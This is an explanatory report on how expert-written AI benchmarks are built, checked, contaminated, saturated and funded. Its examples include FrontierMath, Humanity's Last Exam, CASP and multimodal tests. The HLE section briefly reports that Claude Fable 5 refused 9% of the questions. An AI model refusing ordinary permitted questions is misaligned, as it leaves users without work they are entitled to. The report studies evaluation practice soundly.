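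Each question comes in three versions. In the first, the model gets an image of the figure. In the second, it gets the whole paper and has to find the figure. In the third, it gets only the question and has to find the paper as well. Comparing the scores shows whether a model fails at reading the figure or at finding it. If the model has no search tool, the third version also works as a blind test, because any correct answers must come from memory, guesswork or clues in the question.

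Models scored between 26 and 46 percentage points lower on LABBench2 than on the matching parts of LAB-Bench. Some of the drop comes from replacing multiple choice with open answers, which removes lucky guesses. A model that scores 80% on four-option questions has worked out only about 73% of them and guessed the rest, so it would lose about 7 points even if the questions were otherwise the same. Most of the drop must have other causes, such as harder questions, the need to find the source, and the loss of clues from the answer options.

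### Video: answers from a single frame

Video-MME has 2,700 four-option questions about videos on subjects such as sport, film and everyday life. *Video-Index* (2026) reports that a model scored 56.7% both without the video and with one frame, and 70.2% with 32 frames. By the formula above, the model worked out about 42% of the answers from the text alone and 60% with 32 frames.

Questions in the newer Video-MME-v2 are much harder to guess without the video. Its scores were 29.3% blind, 28.0% with one frame and 36.4% with 32 frames. On another test, MMSI-Video-Bench, the score was 28.7% blind and 28.3% with 32 frames. That test has few textual shortcuts, but its score is weak evidence of how well the model understands video, because the frames didn't help. They may have missed the evidence, since 32 frames from a ten-minute video are about 19 seconds apart and can easily skip a brief action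 such as a kick.

Speech is another possible shortcut. If a model can answer from the transcript alone, the question tests reading rather than understanding of the video. LF-VideoQA checks for this by giving models only the subtitles, only written descriptions of each ten-second clip, or both.

*Ego-EXTRA* (2025) shows that questions made from a transcript can still depend on the video. It takes questions from recorded conversations between experts and the trainees they were helping, adds wrong answers, and uses human reviewers to check that each question needs the video. Text-only models scored between 8.67% and 26.65%, compared with 20% for guessing. Video models averaged only 33%, compared with 90% for people.

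### Sound: the cow that nobody had to hear

One item in the audio test MMAU asks for the source of "the moo sound", so a model can answer "a cow" without hearing the recording.

*All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (Foo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 1,000 MMAU questions with and without the recordings. The models averaged 68.6% with the audio and 44.6% without it, where guessing would give 25%. Foo and colleagues report that the models kept 65% of their score without the audio. Corrected for guessing, the averages fall to 58% and 26%, so the text alone accounts for a little under half of the models' performance.

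Medical recordings show the same pattern. In *MedMosaic* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 60.5% with the audio and 38.1% without it. The weakest of the three models tested both ways, Audio Flamingo 3, scored 24.1% and 21.0%, so it barely used the sound. *Robustness assessment of large audio language models in multiple-choice evaluation* (2025) found that text-only models beat an older audio model, Qwen-Audio-Chat, on MMAU and on a similar test, MMAR.

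Foo and colleagues also cut each recording into two to five equal pieces and played the models one piece at a time. Of the questions that models could answer only with the audio, about 96% were answerable from at least one piece. This figure overstates how often a single piece is enough, because each piece gives the model another chance to guess. A model that guessed at random on five pieces would get a four-option question right at least once 76% of the time.

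The average scores on half a recording are better evidence. On MMAU's music questions, models scored 65.9% with the full recording and 64.6% with half. On speech questions, their scores fell from 67.2% to 57.5%, presumably because the missing half sometimes contained words needed to answer. A test of whether a model can follow a whole piece of music would need questions about how the piece changes from beginning to end.

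## Can measurements, records or models replace the expert's label?

Benchmark makers can avoid paying an expert for every answer if they can use a later measurement, an experimental result, a program that checks solutions, or another model instead. Each saves some expert labour, but somebody still has to choose the questions and often check them.

### Time series: the next values are the answer

A time series is a sequence of measurements taken at regular intervals, such as a building's electricity use each hour. Researchers show a model the earlier part of a series and compare its forecast with the values that followed, so nobody has to judge the answer.

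*GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) contains 23 datasets with about 144,000 time series on subjects such as energy, sales and transport. The last 10% of each dataset is kept for testing. The benchmark has 97 combinations of dataset, measurement interval and forecast length. For most datasets, a long forecast covers 15 times as many steps as a short one.

One of its two error measures is the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE). In this invented example, a model forecasts three hours of electricity use. The baseline is a "seasonal naive" forecast, which repeats the value from the same hour of the previous day.

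| Hour | Actual use (kWh) | Model's forecast | Model's error | Baseline forecast | Baseline's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | 100 | 90 | 10% | 120 | 20% |
| 19:00 | 80 | 84 | 5% | 60 | 25% |
| 20:00 | 50 | 60 | 20% | 55 | 10% |

The model's average error is 11.7%, and the error of the baseline, which repeats yesterday's values, is 18.3%. GIFT-Eval divides the first by the second, which gives 0.64. Lower is better, and a model that scores 1 is no more accurate than the baseline.

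Under MAPE, the same 10 kWh miss counts as a 10% error at six o'clock and a 20% error at eight, and the percentage becomes enormous when the true value is close to zero. The other measure, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), doesn't have this problem and also accounts for the uncertainty in the model's forecast. In effect, it adds up the Brier scores for every question of the form "Will the value be below x?"

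Some of the 2024 results are hard to believe. On one solar-power dataset, the model Crossformer had a MAPE 120 billion times the baseline's, presumably because MAPE divides by the actual value and solar panels produce nothing at night. On one taxi dataset, its MAPE was about two trillionths of the baseline's. It ranked first on CRPS on both datasets. Scoring can be faulty even when the answer key consists of measurements, and a person still has to notice the faults.

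### How training data leaks into time-series tests

Many recent forecasting models learn from huge collections of time series, then forecast others that were supposedly absent from their training data. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced the 401 datasets used with 22 such models in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*. Only 6% had never been in any model's training data. Overlaps are easy to miss because people rename and rescale the data, and one set of electricity records circulates under three names.

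Aksu and colleagues used Moirai, a forecasting model that comes in three sizes, to measure the effect of overlap between training and test data. They compared a version trained only on clean data with an earlier version whose training data had included about 0.1% of the test data. The table shows both versions' MAPE, relative to the baseline, on medium-length forecasts of five-minute traffic data from Seattle.

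| Model size | Trained on some test data | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Base | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Large | 0.33 | 0.85 |

The largest model gained the most, probably because it can memorise more. Without the clean version for comparison, a reader would conclude that larger models are much better at forecasting traffic.

This is one of the most extreme cases. Meyer and colleagues report that the leak lowered the large model's error by an average of 34 points, where the baseline's error is 100, but that average covers only four of the nine sets of series in the original table. On the other five, which had only short forecasts, the leak made almost no difference on average. The original table also seems to contain a copying error, since some results for hourly Seattle traffic are identical to those for another dataset.

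A model can also benefit from leakage without having seen the test series. In a 2024 experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz, which Meyer and colleagues describe, two models forecast passenger numbers on the Madrid metro. Neither had metro data. Both had data on the city's buses, trains and roads, but the first model's data stopped at the start of the test period and the second's continued to the end of it. The second model's average error was 43% lower, because the same events tend to reduce passenger numbers on both the buses and the metro.

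Meyer and colleagues looked for the same effect in the stock market crash of early 2020. They trained small models on seven share indices from other markets and from the Dow Jones, then tested them on forecasting the S&P 500. Models whose training data ran through 2020 had an average error of 190 index points up to 1 May, compared with 217 for models whose data stopped in 2019. The models with the later data did better in 8 of 10 runs, a result that would happen by luck about 5% of the time. The experiment covers only one crash, but it suggests that the leak matters even when the related series are a tiny part of the training data.

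To avoid leakage, Meyer and colleagues propose testing only on measurements made after the newest model's training data ends, but this means waiting for new data, which also slows down event forecasting. Even a leak-free test covers only part of the job, because an accurate forecast of hospital admissions doesn't show that a model could decide how many nurses to call in.

### CASP: structures that nobody has published

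Tests of protein structure prediction can use answers that laboratories have already found but not yet published. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and finding that shape by experiment can take months or longer. Every two years, a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) collects newly solved structures from laboratories. It gives entrants each protein's amino acid sequence, and they predict the shape before the structure becomes public.

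CASP says that nearly 100 research groups submitted more than 80,000 predictions in its 2024 round, CASP16. About 50 laboratory groups in 14 or 15 countries supplied structures, according to slides by Kryshtafovych, one of the organisers. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (2025), by the organisers, explains that independent assessors compare the predictions with the measured structures. The assessors work blind until a meeting shortly before the results come out.

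GDT_TS, a standard score, is calculated by laying the predicted shape over the measured one and finding the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The score is the average of the four percentages, so 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% give a score of 70.

*CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* concludes that predicting the fold of a single protein domain, a section that folds as a unit, is nearly solved. Entrants did not miss the fold of any target. Groups of proteins that bind together are much harder to predict. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that more than 30% of these targets were highly challenging, especially antibodies bound to the molecules they recognise. Each entrant got only about a quarter of the challenging targets right.

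CASP is probably the most convincing of the substitutes, because its answers are physical measurements that entrants cannot look up. But it relies on a great deal of expert labour that laboratories have already done for their own research. It can test only proteins whose shape somebody has managed to measure, which excludes those that are hardest to measure. It also doesn't test the practical skill of preparing a measurable sample, which biologists learn largely at the bench.

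### Predicting the result of an experiment

The same idea works for other kinds of experiment. In an invented example, a test item describes a study in which researchers gave mice a drug that blocks an enzyme, and asks whether the mice's blood sugar rose, fell or stayed the same after two weeks. The answer key is the result the researchers found.

*SciPredict* (2026) tested leading models on predicting experimental results in the natural sciences. The models were right 14% to 26% of the time, compared with about 20% for experts in the relevant field. They were consistently more accurate when given background knowledge that people had selected for each question.

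Matching the experts here is a modest achievement, since they were wrong four times out of five. A model with this accuracy would be useful to a laboratory mainly if it could identify which of its predictions were reliable. If a laboratory plans 100 experiments and a model correctly predicts 25 of the results, the laboratory still has to run all 100 unless the model can identify at least some of the 25. *SciPredict* found that the models were poor at identifying their reliable predictions, and treats this as a more serious weakness than their low accuracy.

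The human baseline may also understate how well experts predict results in their own laboratories, because journals prefer surprising results. Suppose 80 of 100 experiments turn out as expected, and journals publish 8 of those and 10 of the 20 surprising ones. An expert who always predicts the expected result is right 80% of the time in the laboratory but only 44% of the time (8 out of 18) on a benchmark made from the published papers.

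The models in *SciPredict* had no web search, so they could not look up the results. A model can still reproduce a result from its training data unless the experiment is newer than that data or still unpublished. Unpublished results are safer, but testers can get them only from laboratories willing to share them, and outsiders can't check them. A published result can also be wrong, and the only sure way to find out is to repeat the experiment.

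Research also involves more than predicting single results. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that scientists ask a series of questions, each depending on earlier answers. A test of separate predictions leaves out the decision about what to try next.

### Open problems that a program can check

A question can be a test item even if nobody knows the answer, as long as checking a solution is much easier than finding one. For example, every selection from the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 has a different sum. Finding four whole numbers below 8 with the same property takes some searching, but checking the answer 3, 5, 6 and 7 takes only a minute, because there are just 16 sums to compare.

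Epoch AI uses this gap in FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of about 50 unsolved problems, each with its own checking program. Epoch AI says its main cost is paying mathematicians, because writing the problems and checkers takes so much work. It also sells access to the checkers, and OpenAI is the only buyer so far. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), a mathematician still has to confirm a solution before it counts in the headline results. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems because their checkers might have failed to recognise a correct solution. It estimates that 10–40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind.

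Most open problems don't fit this format because they ask for a proof that something holds in infinitely many cases. The puzzle above comes from one of these problems. If the n numbers are the powers of two starting from 1, the largest is half of 2ⁿ. In 1931 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked whether the largest number must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, however large n is, which no list of examples can prove.

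FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch released in September 2026, requires a proof in Lean, a formal language that a machine can check. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems that were still open (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*). He looked for conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. A model can either prove or disprove each conjecture, so the benchmark can include conjectures that turn out to be false.

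In the benchmark run, each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access but can search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. A separate program accepts a proof only if the proof establishes exactly the original statement and adds no assumptions, so a model cannot pass by redefining a term.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, and the other four models tested solved none. Epoch made further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets and different software.

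| | Benchmark run | All attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at each conjecture | One | Varied, up to six |
| Conjectures solved by GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 68 (3%) | 5 of 68 (7%) |
| Computing cost | Roughly $20,000 | More than $220,000 |

The other models scored zero without extra attempts, so only the first column can fairly be compared with their scores. The second column shows what the model can achieve with more attempts. Two of the five conjectures were resolved in only one of three attempts, so the result of a single run depends partly on luck.

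Even the score of 3% depended on the prices used to apply the spending limit. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software used those of a cheaper model, and attempts that hit the limit had actually cost $545–572. Epoch corrected for this by discarding a third solution, which had cost $405. That solution answered Erdős's question from 1931 in the negative by showing that sets exist whose largest number is an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ when n is large enough.

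Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October 2026, many through a large release of proofs by OpenAI. Future models may learn those proofs in training. Epoch can compare models on only the unsolved conjectures, but every attempt to solve those has failed so far, so scores on them should be lower.

Checking a proof by machine avoids the roughly 12 hours of expert time that First Proof's graders spent on each submission, but the model must also write the proof in Lean, which can be a huge task. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalised. A model scores zero if it finds a correct argument but can't formalise it within the budget, or if it makes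 useful but only partial progress.

The test also doesn't cover choosing the problem, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe as the harder part of much mathematical research. People still need to read a proof after it has been verified. Bloom wrote short explanations of the five solutions but regards them as placeholders until experts have worked through the ideas.

### Models as question writers

A model can write questions, produce variations on existing ones, or screen them, as the models did for HLE. Questions are easiest to vary when a program can recalculate the answer. For example, the chance of exactly two heads in four coin tosses is 3/8. If a program changes four tosses to five, it can calculate the new answer, 5/16, and a model that has memorised 3/8 will get the new question wrong. Medical questions are harder to vary. If a model changes a patient's age from 40 to 4, the right dose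 changes and perhaps the likely diagnosis too, so a doctor has to check the whole question again.

When a model writes both the question and the answer, the answer is only as reliable as the model. It also can't write a reliable key for a question it can't solve, which limits how hard the test can be. One way around this is to start with the answer. For example, a model can multiply two large primes to create a factoring problem, or insert an error into a correct proof for the test-taker to find. But few professional questions can be written this way.

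Model-written questions may also favour related models. Suppose a model writes 1,000 questions and answers 50 of them wrongly in the answer key. A newer model from the same company, trained on much of the same data, repeats 20 of those mistakes, while an unrelated model repeats 5. The related model gains a lead of 1.5 percentage points without being any better. Checking the key against the related model's answers would reveal none of the 20 mistakes they share, while the unrelated model's answers would reveal at least 15 of them.

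In FrontierMath Erdős, an AI system translated 18 conjectures into Lean, and Bloom checked whether each translation meant the same as the original. This is a good use of an expert's time because the statement of a conjecture is far shorter than its proof.

A correct translation can still depend on interpretation. In an earlier project on Erdős problems, an AI agent worked on a problem that used the term "density", which can have several meanings. The agent disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, and the problem is still open under a third. Only someone who knows the subject can say which version is worth asking about.

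Models can also produce far more questions than anyone has judged worth answering. The OEIS Open benchmark has 492 conjectures that an AI system translated from an encyclopaedia of number sequences. Adamczewski and Bloom call the mathematical significance of these conjectures uncertain. Bloom's list is much shorter, but he had reasons for including each problem.

Experts could check a sample of model-written questions instead of all of them. If they check 100 questions chosen at random from 1,000 and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3%. At 15 minutes per question and $100 an hour, checking the sample costs $2,500, compared with $25,000 for the full set. If the sample does contain errors, experts have to check the rest. And for questions that take two specialists a day each, like the FrontierMath problems discussed earlier, even the sample would cost $160,000.

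### Decisions that no record can settle

Hospital records might provide the correct answers for medical benchmarks, as later measurements do for time series. For example, testers could give a model the notes on a feverish two-year-old, ask whether the child should see a doctor the same day, and mark the answer according to what happened next.

But the record shows only what happened after the choice that was made. If the child stayed at home and recovered, nobody knows what would have happened at the clinic. A good decision can also turn out badly. If one child in 1,000 with those symptoms has a dangerous infection, advising the parents to wait will look right in 999 cases and badly wrong in the other, and the record doesn't show whether the risk was worth taking. Researchers could estimate the risk from thousands of similar cases, but they would still need doctors and parents to decide how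 much of it to accept.

Other answers arrive too late to be useful. It may take a decade to find out whether a treatment adds years to a patient's life, and by then the model that recommended it will have been replaced many times. Hands-on skill is also hard to test in writing. An experienced virologist may notice that a cell culture looks wrong before any instrument does, and may not be able to explain how. A written question about what to do with a contaminated culture reveals the contamination, so it can't test whether the model would have noticed it, which is the part that takes experience.

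## How long does an expert-made test stay useful?

A test can stop being useful in two ways. Models may learn its content (contamination), or they may become so good at the subject that they answer nearly everything correctly (saturation). A contaminated test needs new questions of the same difficulty, while a saturated one needs harder questions, which cost more to write and check.

### Telling contamination from saturation

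Both problems make scores rise. To separate them, a test maker can keep some questions private and compare a model's scores on the public and private parts. Suppose the two parts are equally hard. Let *a* be the share of questions that a model can answer unaided, and *c* the share of public questions whose answers it has memorised. If the memorised questions are a random selection, then:

public score = a + c(1 − a)

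private score = a

The gap between them is c(1 − a). In this invented example, the model has memorised 20% of the public answers.

| Questions the model can answer unaided | Public score | Private score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 10% | 18 points |
| 50% | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| 90% | 92% | 90% | 2 points |

The gap between the two parts of the test nearly closes as the model improves, although the same number of answers leaked each time. Once a test is close to saturation, comparing them can't show whether memorised answers raised the earlier scores.

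The comparison also won't detect the problem if a developer trains a model on thousands of problems in the style of a test without using any of its questions. The model will then do better on both parts, but it may not have improved much at the wider subject. In the VSI-Bench experiment described earlier, training on part of the test raised the model's score on the rest by 17.9 points, even though the model saw no images.

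Differences in how testers run a model can also look like contamination. OpenAI reported that its o3-mini model solved more than 32% of FrontierMath with a Python tool, while Epoch AI measured 11%. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, pointed out that OpenAI had let the model reason for far longer than ordinary users could. Because OpenAI had access to most of the answers, the gap might make a sceptic suspect that it had trained on them.

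### How large are the measured effects?

Contamination can have a very large effect, as it did on the Moirai model's traffic forecasts. But Moirai forecasts numerical series, so that result is weak evidence of how much a language model gains from leaked exam questions.

The evidence for FrontierMath is weaker. GPT-5.4 Pro missed 58% of the held-out Tier 1–3 problems and scored ten points higher on the ones whose solutions OpenAI has. By the formula above, that lead would mean it had memorised about 17% of those solutions' answers (10 divided by 58). But with roughly 240 accessible problems and 50 held-out ones, sampling error alone gives the lead a margin of about plus or minus 15 points, so the result is compatible with anything from no memorisation to memorisation of 43% of the answers.

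Another check is to ask slightly different versions of the same question, since a memorised answer will fit only the original. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses groups of four related prompts about everyday tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture. The top five models got 96–98% of single answers right, but averaged 85.8% on a stricter score that required consistent success within a group.

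That drop is not evidence of memorisation, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Most of the wrong answers involved reading images, which suggests another cause.

### Dated lifetimes

The table shows how the best scores on HLE and FrontierMath Tier 4 have changed. Several rows are not directly comparable because the questions or conditions changed.

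| Test | Date | Best score | Questions and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | Early 2025 | 8.0% | Full set, without tools |
| HLE | Early 2025 | 13.4% | Text-only questions, without tools |
| HLE | February 2025 | 26.6% | More than 3,000 questions, with web research |
| HLE | August 2026 | 55.5% | An older model answered questions that the leading model refused |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5% | Original 50 problems |
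| FrontierMath Tier 4 | June 2026 | 88% | Corrected set |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | September 2026 | 97.6% | Corrected set |

The first two HLE scores come from Phan and colleagues. Models that cannot read images could be tested on just the text-only questions, so the gap between 8.0% and 13.4% doesn't show how much easier those questions were.

OpenAI's deep research, an agent that spends up to half an hour gathering information, scored 26.6%. Fortune (2025) called this a nearly threefold jump over the previous leaders, which had scored about 9%. Some of the jump may have come from questions whose answers were easy to find online. Scale AI says that removing searchable questions and acting on community feedback later reduced the public set from 2,700 questions to 2,500.

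Differences like these make it hard to say which model holds the record. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* notes that people often confuse scores on the full test with scores on the text-only part, and that the official leaderboard focuses on models without tools. The 55.5% in the table is the score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, which also relays Artificial Analysis's results, gives the same model 53% and reports that the model refused 9% of the questions.

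HLE is therefore not yet saturated, even though wrong answer keys limit its scores to about 85%. The best score rose by 47.5 points in the 19 months to August 2026, or 2.5 points a month. At that rate, it would reach the ceiling in about August 2027. This projection is rough, because progress may slow as the easier questions run out.

FrontierMath Tier 4 stayed useful for 14 months. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem no AI had solved. The score matches 40 correct answers on the 41 private problems in the corrected set. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

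Part of the rise came from correcting the test. Epoch fixed or deleted 19 of the original 50 problems, so even a perfect model might have scored only about 62% on the original set. AI Catalog, relaying a report from The Decoder, describes Claude Fable 5's 88% as a gain of more than 78 points over the score Anthropic's Opus 4.5 got in early 2026. If the older score came from the original problems, that comparison exaggerates the improvement.

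The corrected version of Tier 4 was useful for only about three months. Epoch released it on 12 June 2026, when the best model could already solve 88% of it, and it was saturated by September. For most of the time Tier 4 was in use, uncorrected errors made its scores too low.

GPQA lasted longer. It came out in November 2023, and Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, the test's hardest version, from its main index 34 months later, on 4 September 2026, because models had saturated it. The test had probably stopped separating the best models before then.

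### Ways to protect a test

Private questions are the strongest protection against contamination. HLE has an extra private set, which Scale AI describes as equal in quality and difficulty to the public one. Epoch AI publishes only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems. (Makers of tests on dangerous subjects also keep questions private because the questions themselves could be hazardous.)

Keeping test problems secret makes errors harder to find, because outsiders can't check them. The first public FrontierMath example contained a meaningless formula, which was online for four months before an outside reader reported it. The reader had needed five minutes to spot it.

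Even private questions are sent to a developer's servers when somebody tests its model there, and the developer could recover them from its logs. One commenter on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, thought OpenAI was somewhat unlikely to do this, at odds of perhaps two to one or better, citing bad publicity, employees who might object or report it, and internal privacy rules. Those odds are not very reassuring when the whole benchmark depends on the questions staying private.

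A cheaper way to protect a published test is to put a marker string, a unique sequence of random characters, in every file. Developers can then search their training data for the string and delete any file that contains it. This relies on their cooperation, and it fails if somebody copies a question onto a forum without the string. A model that can recite the string was almost certainly trained on at least one of the files, but failure to recite it doesn't rule out training on the questions.

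Makers can also keep the answers on their own server. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists an official grading server for CritPt v2, a science test. Outsiders can use the server to score a model without receiving the answer key. But someone who submits the same responses twice, with one answer changed, can work out from the scores whether that answer is right. The makers therefore have to limit submissions, which also restricts honest researchers.

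Replacing the questions regularly removes much of the need to keep them secret. Glazer has suggested collecting about 30 new problems a month, testing all the models at once, and then publishing the problems. Epoch reportedly offered contributors $300–$1,000 per problem. At that rate, the fees would be $9,000–$30,000 a month, not including the cost of checking the problems. The results would also be imprecise. If a model solves half of 30 problems, its score has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, and the difficulty of the problems may vary from month to month.

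Artificial Analysis (2026) announced on 27 October that most of its index relied on private data for the first time. Private tests make up 60% of the index by the published weights. The index also uses HLE-Diamond, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes as a refined and updated set of 1,000 questions. The company now classes the original HLE as a legacy test. Readers can check only the public questions in the index and have to trust the owners of the private ones.

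### The dispute over OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

Nat Friedman, a technology investor, paid for a pilot version of FrontierMath. OpenAI then commissioned 300 problems. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns all 300 and can see every problem and the solutions to all but a held-out set of 50. Epoch can test any company's models and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

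When Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024, it did not mention OpenAI. The contract required Epoch to get permission to do so, which it had requested but received only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI said o3 had scored just over 25% on the benchmark, while earlier models had scored less than 2%. A new version of the FrontierMath paper, released at the same time, thanked OpenAI for its support but did not mention the company's access to the answers.

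That access became public in January 2025, after an Epoch contractor complained on LessWrong (Fortune, 2025). Epoch had told contributors not to email the problems or use online editing tools, and most of them believed only Epoch would use their work, according to The Decoder. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. Epoch later acknowledged that the contract had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. It had told some of them, but not systematically.

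Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that a held-out set allowed independent checks. But Glazer said Epoch was still developing that set, so nobody could yet use it to check the o3 score. Glazer personally believed the score was genuine, and OpenAI staff said they had not used FrontierMath data to guide o3's development.

The critics worried mainly that a developer with the answers could test hundreds of small experimental models and keep whichever changes raised the score, as well as training on the answers. Other companies can't do this if they have to wait for Epoch to test a finished model. Some contributors had also hoped to create a warning sign of dangerous progress, and would not have wanted to help speed that progress up. One contributor said even a written promise would not be very reassuring, because outsiders would have no obvious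 way to check it and developers often train on test data without noticing.

One argument for developer funding is that without OpenAI's money, Epoch's benchmark might have been much smaller or might not have existed. Epoch approached several potential funders before it made the agreement with OpenAI, which also provided technical expertise. Epoch kept the right to publish results that are bad for OpenAI, and a developer has its own reasons to want a test that its models haven't memorised. One commenter who explained the critics' case nevertheless thought the benefit of informing the public outweighed the risk of speeding up AI development.

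Later results suggest that access to the problems did not determine which model scored highest. Claude Fable 5 led both parts of FrontierMath in June 2026, beating OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by about 13 points on Tier 4, although Anthropic had no access to the private problems. These results don't show whether access gave OpenAI's models a smaller advantage. The held-out set also offers limited protection, because OpenAI receives those 50 problems and could pay mathematicians to solve them.

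Epoch now states on FrontierMath's page that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, and links to a conflict-of-interest statement. Readers can consider this when judging the scores, but the disclosure came too late for mathematicians who would have refused to take part had they known.

### Cost per useful month

Dividing a test's development cost by the months before saturation gives its cost per useful month. Epoch has not published what FrontierMath cost, but a LessWrong commenter used Epoch's job advertisements to estimate $400,000 to $2 million. The commenter assumed about 1,000 problems, far more than the 300 that OpenAI commissioned.

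The commenter's middle assumptions give a lower total for 300 problems, about $425,000. This includes about $117,000 for a project leader on $200,000 a year for seven months, $150,000 for the problems at $500 each, and $60,000 for ten mathematicians each paid $2,000 a month for three months. Overheads add another 30%.

For Tier 4, the table assumes that each problem takes 40 hours to write and that two specialists spend 16 hours each checking it, which comes to $7,200 per problem at $100 an hour. The HLE figure uses the earlier estimate of $1,700 per question, which counts contributors' unpaid work as if they had been paid by the hour.

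| Test | Assumed cost | Useful life | Cost per month | Cost per question per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | $425,000 | 19 months (until a model reached 87%) | $22,400 | $75 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | $360,000 | 14 months | $25,700 | $514 |
| HLE | $4.25 million | 31 months (projected) | $137,000 | $55 |

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) costs the most per month but the least per question, and its scores are more precise because it has more questions. It costs about $16,000 a month if we count only the $500,000 in prizes.

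Tier 4's monthly cost depends heavily on which months count as useful. If only the three months after the corrections count, the cost rises to $120,000 a month, excluding the corrections themselves. A harder replacement would probably also cost more per month than the 14-month figure for Tier 4. If it took twice as many hours to build and lasted ten months, it would cost $72,000 a month, nearly three times as much.

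### Who pays for replacements, and who owns them?

AI companies have the money and the strongest reasons to pay for replacement questions. OpenAI commissioned the harder problems that followed FrontierMath's first 300. Epoch's open problems can also replace saturated questions, and OpenAI is so far the only buyer of access to the programs that check their solutions. Contributors receive a fee or credit as authors, but a company may own the questions it pays for and control who else can see them.

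Other replacements belong to companies with their own commercial interests. Artificial Analysis now uses a private coding test from Cognition, which sells AI coding agents, and a public long-document reading test from Surge, which sells training data to AI developers. If a company's test makes a customer's model look bad, the company may be reluctant to publish the results.

Google is using a public contest to renew Humanity's First Exam, a test of everyday tasks. *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites people to submit, by 15 December 2026, questions that current models get wrong. Google has published only about 20% of the test's 544 prompts, so outsiders can't check most of the questions used to compare its models with OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

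Some mathematicians would prefer tests that no company owns. In a discussion among users of the proof assistant Lean, one participant proposed open benchmarks without confidentiality agreements and added that there was "no money in it, but that would be the point" (Lean community, 2025). The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had already announced a benchmark of his own, and others debated whether asking mathematicians to write questions for free was good or exploitative. Anyone could check an open test for errors, but developers could train on its questions as soon as they were published, so volunteers would have to keep writing new ones.

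## How well can small expert tests track progress?

A small test can show a large change in what models can do, but it often can't show which of two good models is better. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from about 5% to 97.6%, which is far too large a rise to be luck, even allowing for the corrections to the test. But a ten-point gap between two models on the same problems could easily be due to chance.

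### How precise is a score?

A model may score well because the experts happened to write problems that suit it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's items as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary set, and asks how the model would do on the whole set. If a model gets a share p of n independent items right, the standard error of its score is:

√(p(1 − p) / n)

About 95% of the time, the score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true figure.

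Tier 4 has 41 private problems, so each is worth 2.4 points. At a score of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25 / 41), or 7.8 points, which gives a margin of error of about 15 points. A model with that score might be able to solve anywhere from 35% to 65% of such problems.

| Test | Items | Value of one item | 95% margin at a score of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (private) | 41 | 2.4 points | ±15.3 points |
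| RadLE, first version | 50 | 2.0 points | ±13.9 points |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 (private) | 285 | 0.4 points | ±5.8 points |
| GPQA | 448 | 0.2 points | ±4.6 points |
| HLE (public) | 2,500 | 0.04 points | ±2.0 points |

(RadLE gives half-marks, so the formula slightly overstates its margin.)

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many items. To reduce Tier 4's margin to 5 points, Epoch would need about 384 problems, which would cost about $2.8 million at the earlier estimate of $7,200 per problem.

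The formula fails near 0% and 100%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, or 40 out of 41 problems, and the formula gives a margin of 4.7 points either side, so the range extends past 100%. For a perfect score the margin would be zero, which would wrongly imply that the model would solve every similar problem. An exact calculation for 40 out of 41 gives a range of 87% to 99.9%.

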